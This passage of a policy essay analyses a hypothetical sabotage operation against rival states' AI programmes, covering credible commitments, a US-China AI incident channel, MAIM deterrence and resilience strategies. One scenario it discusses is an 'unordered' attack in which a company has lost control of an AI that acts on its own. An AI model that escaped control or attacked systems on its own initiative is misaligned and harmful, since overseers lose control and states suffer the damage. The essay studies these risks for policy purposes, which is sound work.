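Some people in the victim states would welcome a halt. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the MAIM paper who is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared it and called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports both, along with Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

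Wanting one's own government to stop AI is very different from letting a foreign laboratory stop it. Even Ansari might demand a harsh response to the deletions. To accept the operation, the victims would also have to believe that the attacker would not profit from it, and the attacker could not prove this by saying it had acted to save the world.

Patell and Guest explain why such promises are hard to believe. They write about an American government trying to reassure its rivals, but the same reasoning applies to an attacker. A promise is credible if breaking it would do the promiser more harm than good. Suppose the home state deposited $100 billion with a neutral country and agreed to forfeit the money if anyone used the laboratory's AI against the victims. That penalty would be large today, but it would become trivial if the AI made the home state's economy grow enormously, and a dishonest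 government could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which honest leaders change their minds or lose office, so a victim who believed the current president might still fear the next one.

Some signals work by imposing costs, while "foreclosure guarantees" would make the harmful act difficult or impossible. An attacker could try several steps, and the more control it gave up, the closer it would come to such a guarantee.

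The laboratory could halt its own program. This would remove the plainest evidence of a selfish motive, but the laboratory could restart at any time. Erasing its own models on the same night as everyone else's would be more convincing. Nobody would then have a lead, and the victims would be responding to a property crime rather than a bid for dominance. However, the laboratory would also have destroyed its means of enforcing the halt, and the eleven developers would recover within a year.

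The attacker could open its data centres to inspectors from the victim states. The inspectors would notice if it restarted training there, which partly addresses the fear that its leaders might change their minds. But inspectors could not find copies of its AI at sites they did not know about.

The attacker could hand its AI and computers to an international body. This would come closest to a guarantee, because the attacker could no longer decide to use them. But governments would first have to create the body, staff it to run the AI, and agree on rules for commanding it. Whoever controlled the body would also have the power that the victims feared. The attacker could not organise this before the attack without revealing its plan, and after it the victims might have only days to decide how to respond.

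In the deletion case, these steps together might turn some victims' anger into a demand for compensation. In the chip case, forgiveness would be very hard to justify to the relatives of the fourteen people who died. Acceptance hardly applies to the unordered case, because nobody at the laboratory decided that a halt was needed. The home state would instead have to persuade the victims that the attack was an accident, which it can prepare to do in peacetime.

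### What states could arrange beforehand

Governments could agree on thresholds, such as a rule that erasing another country's frontier models counts as a hostile act by the state that orders it. An attacker would then be less likely to wrongly expect other governments to tolerate the operation. But as with MAIM's proposed escalation ladder, each government might worry that rivals would treat anything below the threshold as permitted.

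Before any attack, inspection could show that a rival was not close to a breakthrough, which would remove a reason for sabotage. After an attack, it could help a home state prove its innocence if the inspectors already had the right to examine the laboratory's logs and were familiar with its systems. Agreeing on that access during a crisis would take too long.

A joint off-switch would let states stop large training runs by a procedure they had accepted. Its value depends on whether one state could use it alone. If either of two states could halt training in both, the one falling behind could do so whenever it chose. If both had to agree, the leading state could refuse, and a frightened rival might go back to planning sabotage. An off-switch would also be an attractive target, because an intruder who captured it could carry out much of the operation in a single step.

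If data centres were built in remote places with their own power supply, bombing them would kill fewer people, and hospitals would be on a separate grid. Remote siting would not prevent deletion, which needs no physical access. It could make a government slightly more willing to bomb, since the government would expect to kill fewer people.

Incident channels require less trust than any of these, and the United States and China have begun to set one up.

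### The US–China incident channel

The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. At the end of that month's summit in Washington between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

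*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and China as saying it would occur in November. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

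It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Bessent said in a speech, reported on 11 November by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), that the two countries were still establishing the direct channel. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, then gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it as due that month.

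The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent, the two presidents agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that a human must be involved in any major military operation. This could discourage a frightened victim from letting an AI counterattack by itself. But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

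A working channel would help most in the unordered case, if the rival were China and the laboratory American, or the reverse. The home state could call within hours, say that one of its companies had lost control of an AI, and pass on technical details that would help the rival stop it. An early call would not prove innocence, but the rival could check what it was told. In the chip case, the two nuclear powers could use the channel for the early call. The channel would do little in the quiet case, because the rival would be calling the government that had attacked it.

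Experts disagree about what should trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would bring earlier warnings, but after the intrusions of 2026 it could bring so many that officials stopped paying attention. Chan's would cover the deletions and the ruined chips, but the call would come only after the damage was done.

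Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In the unordered case, the victim can't tell which has happened. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but he finds it unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

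Neither government can report an incident it has not heard about. Triolo says both would first need domestic rules that make AI companies disclose serious incidents, and probably some technical staff for the channel. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary that cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, 玉渊谭天 wanted the November talks to settle what counts as a major risk, how quickly each side must report, and what happens if a side doesn't report in time. A laboratory that had carried out the deletions deliberately would ignore such rules, so its government might learn of the attack from the victims.

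The channel could also close when the two countries most need it. In 1998 they signed an agreement to make encounters between their ships and aircraft safer. Meetings under it stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The AI dialogue depends on the trade talks, so a tariff dispute could also interrupt it. In the deletion case, at least three of the five victim states would have to get their information some other way.

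### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes a broader programme for the United States in place of MAIM's threats of sabotage. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and its ability to attribute attacks, and would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The programme centres on resilience, which includes dispersing, concealing and defending AI infrastructure, and preparing the whole country to function during disruption.

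He thinks peace between the nuclear powers in the Cold War really came from "guaranteed retaliation" after a first strike, and he wants an equivalent for AI. He argues that MAIM reverses this logic by making the first strike a routine tool of policy. Under his programme, an attacker could not expect to avoid retaliation.

In the deletion case, if the eleven developers had kept offline copies of their weights, they could have been working again within days, and their governments would have had less damage to retaliate for. But backups might also convince an attacker that erasing files was pointless and that it had to ruin the chips instead, which would be far more dangerous for everyone.

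Mazarr admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Two parts of his programme conflict, because a country that conceals its AI infrastructure makes it harder for its rival to see that it is doing nothing alarming. Guaranteed retaliation may also not deter a laboratory whose leaders think the alternative is human extinction.

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and keeping the ability to respond. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to AI in their "AGI Rideout" strategy, which draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. Their first aim is to avoid disaster, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather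 than to win the AI race or slow it. A government that could ride out the operation would have time to learn who was responsible before it chose a response.

People who share Yudkowsky's fears would object that Rideout leaves the main danger in place. If they are right that the next system could kill everyone, a country would gain very little by preparing to survive its rivals' weapons. Even if they are wrong, a laboratory that believed them would have as strong a motive for the operation as before. A rival might also be unable to tell whether new American defences against AI-enabled weapons were preparations for an American attack.

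Patell and Guest focus on what foreign governments fear. They suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling." One idea is to write sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. They respond to the objection that this concedes too much by noting that the United States would benefit from avoiding a war.

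Their case depends on foreign governments being unsure. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one for trampling. With invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the rival's overall estimate of being trampled is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

If American restraint lowers the last figure to 0.25, the estimate falls to 0.05, which may be low enough to stop the rival from attacking. The restraint does not have to be permanent if the rival expects to catch up.

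The operation would undo this. If an American laboratory crippled everyone else's AI, a rival might raise the second figure to 0.8 and the third to 0.9, which would bring its estimate to 0.36. Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not fully reassure a government that already expected the United States to gain such an advantage and misuse it. They also expect rivals to overestimate how closely American companies are tied to the state. A laboratory outside the government's control could therefore destroy overnight a reputation for restraint that the government had spent years building.
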